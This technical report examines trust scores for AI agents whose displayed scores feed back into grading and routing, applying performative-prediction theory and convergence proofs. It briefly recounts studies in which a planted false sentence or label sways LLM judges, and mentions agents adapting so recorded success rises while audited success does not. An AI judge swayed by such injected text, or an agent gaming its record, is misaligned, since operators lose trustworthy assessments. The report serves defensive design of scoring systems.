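# Trust scores for AI agents that change the data they are computed from: when retraining settles, and when the settled score can be trusted

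## What a trust score is and how it comes to change its own data

A trust score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a system assigns to an AI agent and uses to decide how much to rely on it. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model (LLM), that carries out tasks such as writing code or checking invoices with little supervision. Systems that run many agents have to choose between them, since agents differ in skill and a few may be faulty or hostile. Checking every piece of work costs too much, so operators look at each agent's record and give those with good marks more work and more say in joint decisions.

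Suppose a company uses a router, a program that assigns each incoming task to one of twenty agents, favouring those with high trust scores. Graders, who may be people or other LLMs, see the agent's current score when they mark each finished task as acceptable or not. Every Sunday the company refits the scores on the week's grades. Even though nobody is cheating, a grader who sees 0.9 beside a doubtful answer may accept the answer because of the score, and that grade then goes into the data for next week's score.

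An agent's true quality, q, is the share of its work on a fixed mix of tasks that a perfect check would find acceptable. Nobody observes q directly, so the trust score, s, is an estimate of it from whatever records the system keeps.

Scores of this kind are already in public use. ERC-8004, a standard launched in January 2026, lets anyone register an AI agent on a blockchain and post feedback about it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records by mid-May 2026. The standard is designed for a client to read earlier feedback, pick an agent, and then add its own feedback for the next client. This is the same loop as the company's weekly one, except that no company runs it. However, Xiong and colleagues found that few of the feedback records could be tied to a verifiable job. Agent marketplaces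 such as Amazon's AWS Marketplace also let customers rate what they bought, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *MiniRep*, and most of the newer schemes still infer future reliability from past behaviour.

A trust score often has more than one use. In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a core agent drops candidates whose reputation falls below a threshold and ranks the others by reputation, cost and how often it has picked them before. The chosen agents then grade one another's solutions. Grades from agents with higher reputations count for more, and the weighted grade raises or lowers each agent's reputation for the next round. The same score therefore affects both which agents get to build a record and how much each agent's grades count in the others' records.

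*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) reserves "reputation" for an agent's public history and "trust" for the private threshold that a client sets, but many system builders use the two words interchangeably. In this report, "trust score" means the number itself, whatever its makers call it.

### How systems compute the score

The simplest trust score is the success rate, the number of acceptable results divided by the number of all results. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that keeps this rate for each agent in each domain. New agents start at 0.5, and an idle agent's score drifts back to 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days. For high-stakes decisions, the system uses a more cautious score, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. An agent with 9 successes in 10 tasks scores about 0.60, and one with 90 in 100 scores about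 0.83, although both have a raw rate of 0.9.

Beta reputation, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to an agent's record, then divides the successes by the total. Nine successes in ten attempts give 10/12, or 0.83, and an agent with no record gets 1/2. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts the method to LLM agents that negotiate with each other repeatedly. The models only count public events, and ordinary code turns the counts into trust. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the old counts a little at each update so that recent behaviour matters more, and steers messages away from agents with poor reputations.

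A moving average needs no counts. The new score is (1 − η) times the old score plus η times the latest result, where η is a fraction between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older results lose weight. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) uses this rule in periodic performance reviews, applying it to a blend of verified success, speed, cost and audit results.

These formulas treat small samples and old evidence differently, but all rest on the unstated assumption that the record is a fair sample of the agent's work. *MDForge* (2026), which uses Beta scores to weight expert agents that help design molecular simulations, gives the textbook guarantee that the score converges to the expert's true reliability as observations accumulate. In practice, it has at most five observations per task, too few for the score to converge. The guarantee holds only if the chance of a good mark does not depend on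 the score. If a high score makes a good mark more likely, a Beta score will still converge in many cases, but to the rate at which graders pass the agent's work, and a larger sample only makes the score a more precise estimate of that wrong figure.

Some systems avoid this problem by using external correctness labels. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) routes questions and weights votes by a reliability record, but it updates that record from labels for every agent in the pool, including those whose answers the system did not choose. A high score therefore cannot get an agent a better label. Open-ended work seldom comes with such labels, and another LLM increasingly judges it instead.

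In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges tools to inspect an agent's finished work, then added one false sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and found it a failure (or a success). Across four judges and five datasets, the sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the same judge had got right without it. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated and reached the correct conclusion, but then followed the false sentence. On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success, which would hurt an agent with an undeserved low score.

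A trust score is a weaker hint than that sentence, though, because it describes the agent's past and contains no claim about the work being graded. Brown and colleagues found that a note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as filler text. A closer comparison is the experiment in *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), in which twelve LLMs graded each other's answers with and without names attached. Names raised the marks of some models and lowered those of others. *The present and future of peer review* cites a bias toward prestige among human reviewers at a computing conference, where those who could see names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors and top universities. It seems safe to say that what graders know about an agent can affect the grade, but each operator would have to measure how much a displayed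 trust score affects it.

### Performative prediction

Machine learning has a theory of predictions that, when acted on, change the outcome they were meant to forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls these predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower risky, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. A later survey, also titled *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), mentions traffic apps that report a quiet road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that these effects can occur without anyone trying to game the prediction.

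Perdomo and colleagues wrote about predictive models in general, so their definitions need slight changes to fit trust scores for AI agents. Let θ be the parameters of the scoring model, the numbers that determine each agent's score. In the simplest case there is one agent and θ is its score. Let Z be a piece of data, such as a task and its grade.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed source. Performative prediction replaces that source with a **distribution map**, a rule that says what data appear once the model with parameters θ is in use:

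D(θ) = the distribution of Z when the system runs on θ.

In this map, the data depend only on the scores currently in use, so using the same scores twice yields the same kind of data both times. This simplification suits graders with steady habits better than agents that learn.

A **loss** is a penalty for predicting badly, which people write as ℓ(Z; θ). A common choice is the squared difference between grade and score. Retraining means collecting data under the current model and then choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data. In its exact form the name is repeated risk minimization:

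θ(t+1) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ(t)).

Here E is the average, and "argmin over θ" means the value of θ that makes it smallest. The data come from the old model, while the search runs over candidates for the new one.

If retraining hands back the model that was already in use, that model is a **fixed point**, or in Perdomo and colleagues' term performatively stable:

θ(PS) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ(PS)).

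The **performative optimum** is the model with the lowest loss on the data that it brings about itself:

θ(PO) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z follows D(θ).

The two formulas differ only in the last bracket. For a fixed point, all candidate models are compared on the same data, while for the optimum each is evaluated on the data it would produce. An operator can therefore check for a fixed point by refitting on this week's grades and seeing whether anything changes. To confirm an optimum, the operator would need to know what grades every other scoring model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare fixed points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that contradicts what they already believe. They also distinguish two ways to lower the loss: learning, which means fitting the present data better, and steering, which means pushing the world toward data that are easier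 to predict.

### The lenient graders

In a simple example invented for this report, an agent has true quality q = 0.6. Its graders see its score s and unintentionally add 0.3s to its recorded success rate. That rate would match its true quality of 0.6 if the score were 0, and would rise to 0.9 if the score were 1. The distribution map therefore assigns to each score s a stream of pass marks that arrive at the rate 0.6 + 0.3s.

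Under squared loss the best single prediction for a stream of passes and fails is their average. So, with enough tasks per week for luck to even out, retraining becomes

s(t+1) = 0.6 + 0.3 s(t).

If the agent's score starts at 0, the successive scores are 0.6, 0.78, 0.834 and 0.850, approaching the solution of s = 0.6 + 0.3s, which is 0.6/0.7 = 0.857. The settled score is therefore 0.257 too high. The graders' leniency added only 0.18 when the score was 0.6, and the rest of the error built up because each higher score made them slightly more lenient the following week.

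Out of 100 tasks, the agent gets 60 right, but the graders pass about 86, including roughly 26 of the 40 bad results. A dashboard that compares predicted with recorded success would still show perfect agreement every week, with both at 0.857.

The performative optimum, the score with the lowest average loss on the grades it produces, is 1. This is further from the true value of 0.6 than the fixed point that retraining finds, which is 0.857. If the operator held the score at 1, graders would pass 90% of the work and the average squared loss would be 0.100, compared with 0.122 at the fixed point and 0.204 at the true value. The loss is lowest at 1 because grades are easier to predict when nearly all of them are passes. This is a small example of steering. The result depends on the grades being pass or fail. With numerical marks whose scatter never changed, the optimum would coincide with the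 fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues give a closely related example, in which a coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin's built-in bias is μ, and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect. The fixed point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), so when ε is positive both exceed μ, and the optimum is the larger of the two.

### Settled, unique, true

With the lenient graders, the score settles at 0.857 wherever it starts. An agent that begins at 1, for example, goes to 0.9, 0.87 and 0.861 on its way there. In other cases, the score may never settle, or it may settle at a value that depends on where it started. Two more invented cases, equally simple, show how each of these can happen.

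Suppose the graders are scrupulous, but the router sends hard tasks to agents with scores of 0.7 or more and easy tasks to everyone else. An agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. With a low score, it gets easy work and its score rises to 0.9. It then gets hard work and its score falls to 0.5, and the cycle repeats as long as the company keeps retraining. The score never settles at 0.7, the agent's true quality on an even mix of tasks, because there is no fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a 1950s result by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon that some self-consistent prediction must exist whenever the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. The router's sharp cut-off breaks that condition. Even where a fixed point exists, retraining may not reach it, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when the data respond weakly enough to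 the model.

Now suppose graders are lenient only toward agents in good standing, adding a flat 0.3 when the score is 0.7 or above and nothing below that. If the agent with q = 0.6 starts at 0.5, retraining settles its score at 0.6, but if it starts at 0.8, perhaps because its maker is well known, its score settles at 0.9. The agent's work is the same in both cases, so the starting score, which most designers treat as a harmless default, determines where the score settles.

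One of those two settled scores is correct, but the single settled score under the original lenient graders is not. So whether a score settles, whether it could have settled elsewhere, and whether it is correct are separate questions. The weekly grades can't show whether a settled score is correct, because a settled score matches them by definition. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the agent's work without knowing its score.

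## Find every route by which the score gets back into the data

A trust score can change the grades it is computed from, for example by making graders more lenient or by leading a router to assign hard tasks. A working system usually has several such routes, and an operator who closes one may leave the others open, so it helps to list them all before measuring or fixing anything.

The operator starts by listing every person and system that reads the score. A search of the code will find the router, but people and other models also see scores on dashboards, in prompts and in contracts. For each reader, the operator writes down what it decides and which records that decision changes, then marks the effect as positive or negative. The effect is positive if a 0.1 rise in an agent's score today, with no change in its ability, would raise its recorded success next week, and negative if it would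 lower it.

Some uses of the score are easy to overlook. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a scheme in which low-trust agents face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while high-reputation agents work with little intervention. That rule changes both which tasks an agent gets and how many of its mistakes are found, so it counts as two routes.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) covers automated decisions about people, such as loans and college places. It classifies each loop by what the decision changes: the pool of applicants, the applicants' real characteristics, the features the system observes, the outcome, or the training data. The table adapts this classification to trust scores, where graders and raters may themselves be agents with scores.

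| Route | Sign | Trouble in the logs | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents get work | Positive: high scorers gather evidence, low scorers get no chance to recover | Agents with no recent tasks, whose scores stopped moving after a few early failures | Assign a small share of tasks at random and record the odds |
| How hard their tasks are | Negative if trusted agents get harder tasks, positive if they get easier ones | Overall success moves while success within each task type stays flat | Score each task type separately, or reweight to a fixed mix |
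| How graders treat trusted agents | Usually positive | The same work gets a different mark when the score is visible | Hide scores and names from graders, and check all agents equally often |
| Whose ratings or votes count | Usually positive, if trusted agents rate one another well | The ranking changes when every rater has equal weight | Recompute the scores with equal weights and compare |
| How the agents adapt | Either | Recorded success rises and audited success does not | Audit a random sample of work without looking at scores |

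A loop's sign shows which way an error will push the next score, but not whether the scores will settle. Pagan and colleagues warn against assuming that positive loops are unstable and negative ones stable. The lenient graders form a positive loop that settles, while the router that gives hard tasks to high scorers forms a negative loop that never settles.

Routes with opposite signs can also cancel out, which hides both. Suppose, in another invented case, that graders add 0.3s to the success rate of an agent with q = 0.6, and that harder tasks take 0.3s away. The score settles at 0.6, which is correct. If the company then hides the scores from the graders but doesn't change the router, the score falls to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, so fixing one route makes the score less accurate.

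### The agent that nobody tries again

The first route in the table does damage even when every grade is right. Suppose agent A has true quality 0.8 and agent B has 0.7. Scores follow the Beta rule, so both start at 1/2. Each agent gets one task. A fails and its score drops to 1/3, while B passes and its score rises to 2/3. From then on, the router sends every task to the agent with the higher score.

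A gets no tasks, so its score cannot change. The router would face a tie only if B's score fell to 1/3, for instance through three failures straight after its first pass. The total chance of B's score ever falling that far is about 3.4%, so after this unlucky start the router never tries A again in more than 96% of cases. The start itself has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%.

An operator who refits the scores on the whole log will get the same scores back. B's score ends up close to 0.7, which is right, and A's 1/3 is what the formula gives for one failure in one attempt. The dashboard shows accurate predictions because every task it now predicts goes to B. But the ranking is wrong, so the company gets about ten fewer acceptable results in every hundred tasks.

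In performative prediction, this pair of scores is called a fixed point. If the company retrained only on recent data, any score for A below 0.7 would also give a fixed point, because a score that low produces no data about A.

The errors that persist are mostly underestimates. If an agent's score is too high, it gets work and the results reveal the error, but an agent whose score is too low gets no work that could correct it. Letting idle scores drift back to 0.5 would not help agent A, because it would still be below the 0.7 needed to get work.

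An exploration bonus, which raises the rank of agents that the router has seldom picked, would do more. Lou and colleagues use one in DRF, but their algorithm first removes every agent below the reputation threshold, so the bonus cannot help an agent that fell below it by chance.

In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), an agent that nobody hires has another way to rebuild its reputation, because results on training benchmarks count as evidence along with paid jobs.

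*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025) points out that taking more tasks lets an agent collect more client reviews. A longer record raises a cautious score, such as the lower confidence bound, even if the agent's results are no better, so a router that ranks by the bound favours agents it has already given more work.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives an earlier formal model of this problem, in which a police department sends one officer to one of two areas each day. An urn represents the department's belief about where crime happens, with red balls for the first area and black balls for the second. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour. Only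 visits can change the urn's contents.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the rates differ at all, even 10% against 11%, the area with more crime eventually gets all the visits with probability 1.

Reports from residents, which arrive whether or not an officer is present, weaken the effect but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on data from two areas of Oakland. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but without residents' reports, the share sent there ended up at 100%.

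Their correction discards some records. When the officer finds a crime, the system keeps the record with a probability equal to the *other* area's share of visits, so an area that gets 90% of the visits loses 90% of its records. Let p be the first area's share and λ₁ and λ₂ the two crime rates. The system keeps records from the first area at the rate p × λ₁ × (1 − p), and from the second at (1 − p) × λ₂ × p. Both rates contain the factor p(1 − p), so the remaining records are in the ratio λ₁ to λ₂.

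In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the right share. Applying the same filter to the input data of PredPol, a commercial program, brought its predictions close to the right ratio, though they stayed noisy.

The urn model also applies to AI agents, which Ensign and colleagues do not discuss, if each ball represents an acceptable result and the router picks agents in proportion to their total acceptable results. Two equally good agents then end up with arbitrary shares of the work, and a reputation based on total successes ranks them by luck.

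For unequal agents, the result is less worrying than in policing, because a city wants patrols in proportion to crime, while a company may be happy for the better agent to get all the work. But the urn gets there very slowly. If A's quality is 0.8 and B's is 0.7, then in the long run the ratio of A's successes to B's doubles only each time A's total grows 256-fold. Unlike a router that always picks the leader, the urn never shuts an agent out, because every agent keeps its starting balls.

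The correction also assumes that the crime the officer finds reflects the true crime rate, as Ensign and colleagues acknowledge. If graders were lenient, the correction would recover the ratio of the inflated rates.

### Random allocation

Suppose the router sends 950 of every 1,000 tasks to the leader and assigns each of the other 50 to A or B with equal probability. A gets about 25 tasks. Its success rate on them has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/25), or 0.08, which is small enough to show that 1/3 is far too low.

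A's 25 random tasks are too few to show that it is better than B, because the true gap is only 0.1. For that gap to reach two standard errors, A needs about 64 trials, which takes roughly 2,560 tasks in all. If A had been worse than B by 0.1, giving it those 25 tasks would have lost the company only 2.5 acceptable results per thousand tasks. With twenty agents, however, each would get only two or three of the 50 random tasks, and the company would have to wait far longer or randomize more.

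The router's other assignments can be useful too if the router records the probability of each one. Suppose half of 1,000 tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, so its true quality is 0.7. The router gives it each easy task with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.1. The agent passes 405 of the 450 easy tasks it gets and 25 of the 50 hard ones. Its raw success rate is 430/500, or 0.86.

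We can correct for this by dividing each success by the probability that the agent would be assigned that task. The easy successes then count as 405/0.9 = 450 and the hard ones as 25/0.1 = 250, which gives the correct total of 700 out of 1,000. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a survey method from 1952, and Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a variant of it. Its drawback is that each hard success counts ten times, so a little luck on rare tasks moves the estimate a lot.

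*Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) applies a refinement of this method to routers that choose between LLMs. A router's logs normally record only how the chosen model did. The estimator first predicts how each model would have done on a query, then corrects that prediction using the model's errors on the queries it did receive, weighted as above. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. Ignoring how the router had made its choices made the estimates inaccurate and the routing substantially worse.

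The method has two conditions that matter for trust scores. First, every agent must have some chance of getting every kind of task. A router that always picks the leader gives A a probability of zero, and no analysis of the log can replace the missing trials. Second, nothing outside the log can influence both the choice of agent and the result. A manager who quietly moves awkward jobs to a favourite agent violates this second condition.

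The Σ-Mem system avoids both conditions by running every agent on every task, but Tsiourvas and colleagues consider this too expensive for most routers.

### Different tasks and different graders

Reweighting works only if the log records each task's type. *AgentReputation* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which one agent has passed 92% of 500 debugging tasks and a newer one has passed 88% of 50. A single score favours the first agent, even when the job on offer is a security audit. The first agent has only 10 audit tasks on record, checked by automated scanners, while the second has 30, reviewed by human experts.

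Separate scores for each type of task solve this but leave less evidence for each score. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) notes that an agent may have only a handful of runs on any one skill. Borrowing evidence from related skills fills the gap, but an attacker can exploit this if the skills are highly correlated.

Graders are harder to correct for, because their marks are the data. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight LLM judges mark the same 20 texts with and without a note showing an earlier mark. The earlier mark was a random number below the pass mark of 4, on a scale of 0 to 5. Seven of the eight judges gave lower marks when they saw it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average mark fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

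GPT-4.1 gave one text similar marks whether the note showed 1.0 or 3.9, but its marks for another text also depended on the size of the number. Leniency in a real system may therefore not increase linearly with the score, although it did in the example of the lenient graders.

The note described the same piece of work, so it was a stronger hint than a trust score would be. The experiment also included no high marks, so it cannot show whether a good score raises grades.

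*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, as judges of sets of story elements. Each set was labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", and half the labels were false. All ten models gave higher marks to sets labelled as their own, by about 0.4 points on average on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had really made the selection. Compared with blind marking, the "your own selection" label tended to raise marks and the "another language model" label tended to lower them.

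Reading the judges' explanations is a poor way to detect whether a visible score influenced their grades. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled answers as coming from an expert, a human, an LLM or an unknown source. Six judges tended to prefer them in that order, yet their explanations hardly ever mentioned the label. A better test is to grade the same work twice, once with the score visible and once without it.

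Leaving the score out of the judge's prompt is simpler and safer than telling the judge to ignore it, which does not work reliably. When Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label while it sorted business messages, its accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points, and a warning removed the loss. On numerical marks, the same warning had no effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger.

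The first verdict also gets back into the data if whoever reviews an agent's appeal can see it. In a set of messages that an earlier classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did.

Blind grading doesn't help when tasks go unchecked. Suppose a company checks every task by a new agent but only one in five by a trusted one, and counts unchecked tasks as passes. An agent with q = 0.8 will score 0.80 while it is new and 0.96 once the company trusts it. The company should calculate the score only from checked tasks, and choose which tasks to check at random.

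### Keeping opinion out of the record

Some designs remove a route entirely. The system in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* settles disputes between agents that write contradictory claims to a shared memory. It weighs each agent's past reliability, among other things, so trusted agents win more disputes. If every win counted as a success, winning would raise an agent's trust score and help it win again. The system therefore changes an agent's score only when an outside check has established whether the agent's claim was correct. It ignores how confident the agent says it is.

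Using an outside checker removes the system's own opinion from the record but leaves other routes open. Someone still has to choose which claims to check, and if winning claims are checked more often, selective observation returns. If the checker can see the trust score, the score may also influence its judgments.

The published tests do not show how well the cut works. They either estimated trust from separate training data or held it at 0.5, so the loop never ran. The rule also cannot make up for poor evidence. On a collection of real rumours from social media, the system was right in only 17.7% of the cases it decided, mainly because its tool for extracting evidence from short posts was weak.

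Where there is no outside check, agents must rely partly on one another's reports. In the system of Li and colleagues, each agent keeps its first-hand rating of a peer separate from its overall opinion, which includes what others have told it, and shares only the first-hand rating when another agent asks. Otherwise one agent's bad experience could be repeated around the group and come back looking like the experience of several agents.

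Opinion still gets into the data, because each agent compares incoming reports with what it already believes and lowers its trust in a witness whose report differs too much. If the belief is wrong, an honest witness will look unreliable, and the agent will ignore the correction unless it already trusts that witness. The update rule also adds a witness's whole tally every time the agent asks for it, so asking twice counts the same experiences twice.

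## Check whether retraining will settle

Once an operator knows how the score feeds back into the data, they can next check whether the weekly refits will settle. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition that guarantees they will. Unless the text names a source, the applications to trust scores below are elementary calculations made for this report.

### The convergence theorem

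The theorem needs one assumption about the data and two about the loss. The distribution map must be ε-sensitive, which means that for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work (amount times distance) needed to turn one pile into the other. Under the lenient graders, scores of 0.6 and 0.8 produce pass rates of 0.78 and 0.84. Getting from the first pass rate to the second means changing 6% of all grades from fail to pass, so W₁ is 0.06. The scores differ by 0.2, so ε = 0.06/0.2 = 0.3.

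The loss must be β-jointly smooth, which means that its gradient (how steeply the loss rises as θ changes) changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data.

The loss must also be γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least γ everywhere:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

Such a loss is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and a larger γ means steeper sides.

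Now let G(θ) be the model that comes from refitting on the data produced under θ. Given the three assumptions, any two models satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = εβ/γ.

If the loop strength ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model, θ(PS), and after t rounds of retraining

‖θ(t) − θ(PS)‖ ≤ ρᵗ ‖θ(0) − θ(PS)‖.

For one score and squared loss, ρ = ε. The loss (y − s)² has the gradient 2(s − y), which changes by 2 per unit of s or of y, so β and γ are both 2 and cancel. Let f(s) be the pass rate when the score is s. The earth mover's distance between two sets of pass-or-fail grades is the difference between their pass rates, so ε is the steepest slope of f, ignoring its sign. Retraining replaces s with f(s), so the slope of f is the feedback slope a, the change in the next score per unit change in the present one. The lenient graders have a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3. If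 they were harsher toward trusted agents by the same amount, a would be −0.3 and ρ would still be 0.3.

This holds if Z contains only the grade. If each record also contains the task's difficulty, and the router chooses that difficulty based on the score, the earth mover's distance also includes the change in difficulty. The theorem's ε can then be large even if the pass rate hardly changes.

### Why the refits draw together

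The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, and the bowls they create. The first bowl is the average loss on data from θ, and its lowest point is at G(θ). The second is the same for data from θ′, with its lowest point at G(θ′). The proof depends on how steep the first bowl can be at the bottom of the second.

The first bowl is flat at G(θ). Because it is strongly convex, its slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from there, so its slope at G(θ′) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.

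Sensitivity and smoothness set a maximum. The second bowl is flat at G(θ′), so if the first one slopes there, the difference must come from the data. The two sets of data are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, and each unit of that distance changes the average gradient by at most β. The slope is therefore at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. (If G(θ′) lies at the edge of the allowed range, the second bowl may not be flat there, but it then slopes in the direction that keeps the inequality true.)

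Putting the two limits together gives

γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖,

and dividing by γ gives the first part of the theorem. Strong convexity holds the refits together, while the response of the data pushes them apart, and ρ measures the second force against the first.

The rest follows from the Banach fixed-point theorem, which applies to maps that shrink all distances by at least a fixed factor. If ρ is below 1, each change in the model is at most ρ times the previous change. The changes add up to a finite total, so the model converges. There cannot be two fixed points, because refitting would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are.

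### How long settling takes

A loop strength just below 1 guarantees convergence but can make it very slow. With a loop strength of ρ = 0.3, a score that starts 0.857 away from its fixed point is within 0.01 of it after four weekly refits. The same reduction takes 43 weeks with ρ = 0.9 and about eight and a half years with ρ = 0.99. An operator who watches a slowly moving score for a month could easily believe it has settled.

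The theorem's rate cannot be improved without further assumptions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which the distance to the stable model shrinks no faster than ρᵗ. It also shows that refitting on a weighted mix of data from earlier rounds cannot shrink the distance faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ in the worst case. At ρ = 0.9, plain retraining is guaranteed to remove at least 10% of the remaining error each round, and no method of mixing in old data can guarantee more than 55%.

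So far we have assumed that each refit has unlimited data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1/2, the model will, with high probability, get close to the stable point and stay close. The number of samples in their bound grows exponentially with the number of values in each record, so the bound is useless for deciding how many tasks to grade.

With a single pass-or-fail score and 100 tasks a week, chance variation typically moves the weekly pass rate by about 0.035 at the lenient graders' fixed point. Some of that chance variation carries over into the next score, so the score varies by about 0.037 around the fixed point. If the slope were 0.9, the same chance variation would make the score vary by about 0.08, so a strong loop also makes a settled score noisier.

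The fixed point may be moving, for instance because the agent's maker keeps updating the agent's underlying model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data that change partly because of the scoring model and partly for outside reasons. If α is the fraction of the data that does not respond to the scoring model, the loop strength becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ. By this formula, having half of an agent's work graded by people who can't see the score would halve the loop strength.

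Retraining then has to follow a stable point that moves, and large outside changes can move it a long way. If the stable point rises by 0.01 a week and the feedback slope is 0.9, the score ends up trailing it by 0.1. With a slope of 0.3, the score trails by about 0.014.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

Ordinary machine learning often does well without strong convexity, but in performative prediction its absence can stop retraining from converging, however weak the feedback is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. For a fixed y, this loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If θ is positive, y is positive, and retraining sets θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1. Retraining alternates between these two values forever unless it starts at exactly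 0.

A designer could make the same mistake with a trust score by fitting it with the absolute error |y − s|. On pass-or-fail grades, this loss is also a straight line in s, so the best score is 1 if more than half the grades are passes and 0 if fewer than half are. Suppose trusted agents get slightly harder tasks, so the pass rate is 0.55 − 0.1s. A score of 0 leads to a pass rate of 0.55, so the next score is 1. That lowers the pass rate to 0.45, so the score returns to 0. With squared loss, the same agent's score would settle at 0.5 within a few weeks.

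Without smoothness, a tiny change in the data can move the lowest point of the loss a long way. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a version of the hinge loss, which is flat on one side of a kink and rises in a straight line on the other. Even with a strongly convex term added, retraining keeps jumping between 2 and −1/(2ε). Making the data less sensitive, which means lowering ε, makes the jumps larger.

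The remaining assumption, a finite ε, fails whenever a small change in the score can cause a sudden change in the data. In the standard example, restated for a trust score, an agent with a score of 1/2 or more gets tasks it always fails, and an agent below 1/2 gets tasks it always passes. Retraining with squared loss then produces the scores 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Moving the score from 0.499 to 0.501 changes every grade, and so does any smaller step across the cut-off, so no finite ε is large enough.

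This example has no fixed point, but it has a performative optimum at 1/2, where the average squared loss is 1/4. Retraining alternates between scores of 0 and 1, where the loss is 1, the highest possible, even though each refit matches the latest data perfectly.

Cut-offs of this kind are common in trust systems, which use them to admit agents, skip checks or raise spending limits. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) warns that thresholds in general can leave a system without a stable point. But a cut-off at a score of 0.5 that raises the pass rate only from 0.8 to 0.85 still leaves a stable point at 0.85.

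Perdomo and colleagues prove that a fixed point exists if ε is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded range, as trust scores between 0 and 1 do. This holds even when ρ is far above 1.

### Loops stronger than 1

Perdomo and colleagues use squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ to show what happens when ρ reaches 1. At ε = 1 there is no fixed point. Above 1 there is a fixed point, but retraining diverges to infinity from any other starting point. A trust score can't do that because it must stay between 0 and 1. The sign of the feedback slope determines what it does instead.

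If the slope is below −1, the score overshoots its fixed point by more with each retraining. This can happen if the router that sends hard tasks to agents with scores of 0.7 or more has a softer cut-off, so that the share of hard tasks rises steadily from none at a score of 0.6 to all at 0.8. The agent still passes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so its pass rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as its score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, a slope of −2.

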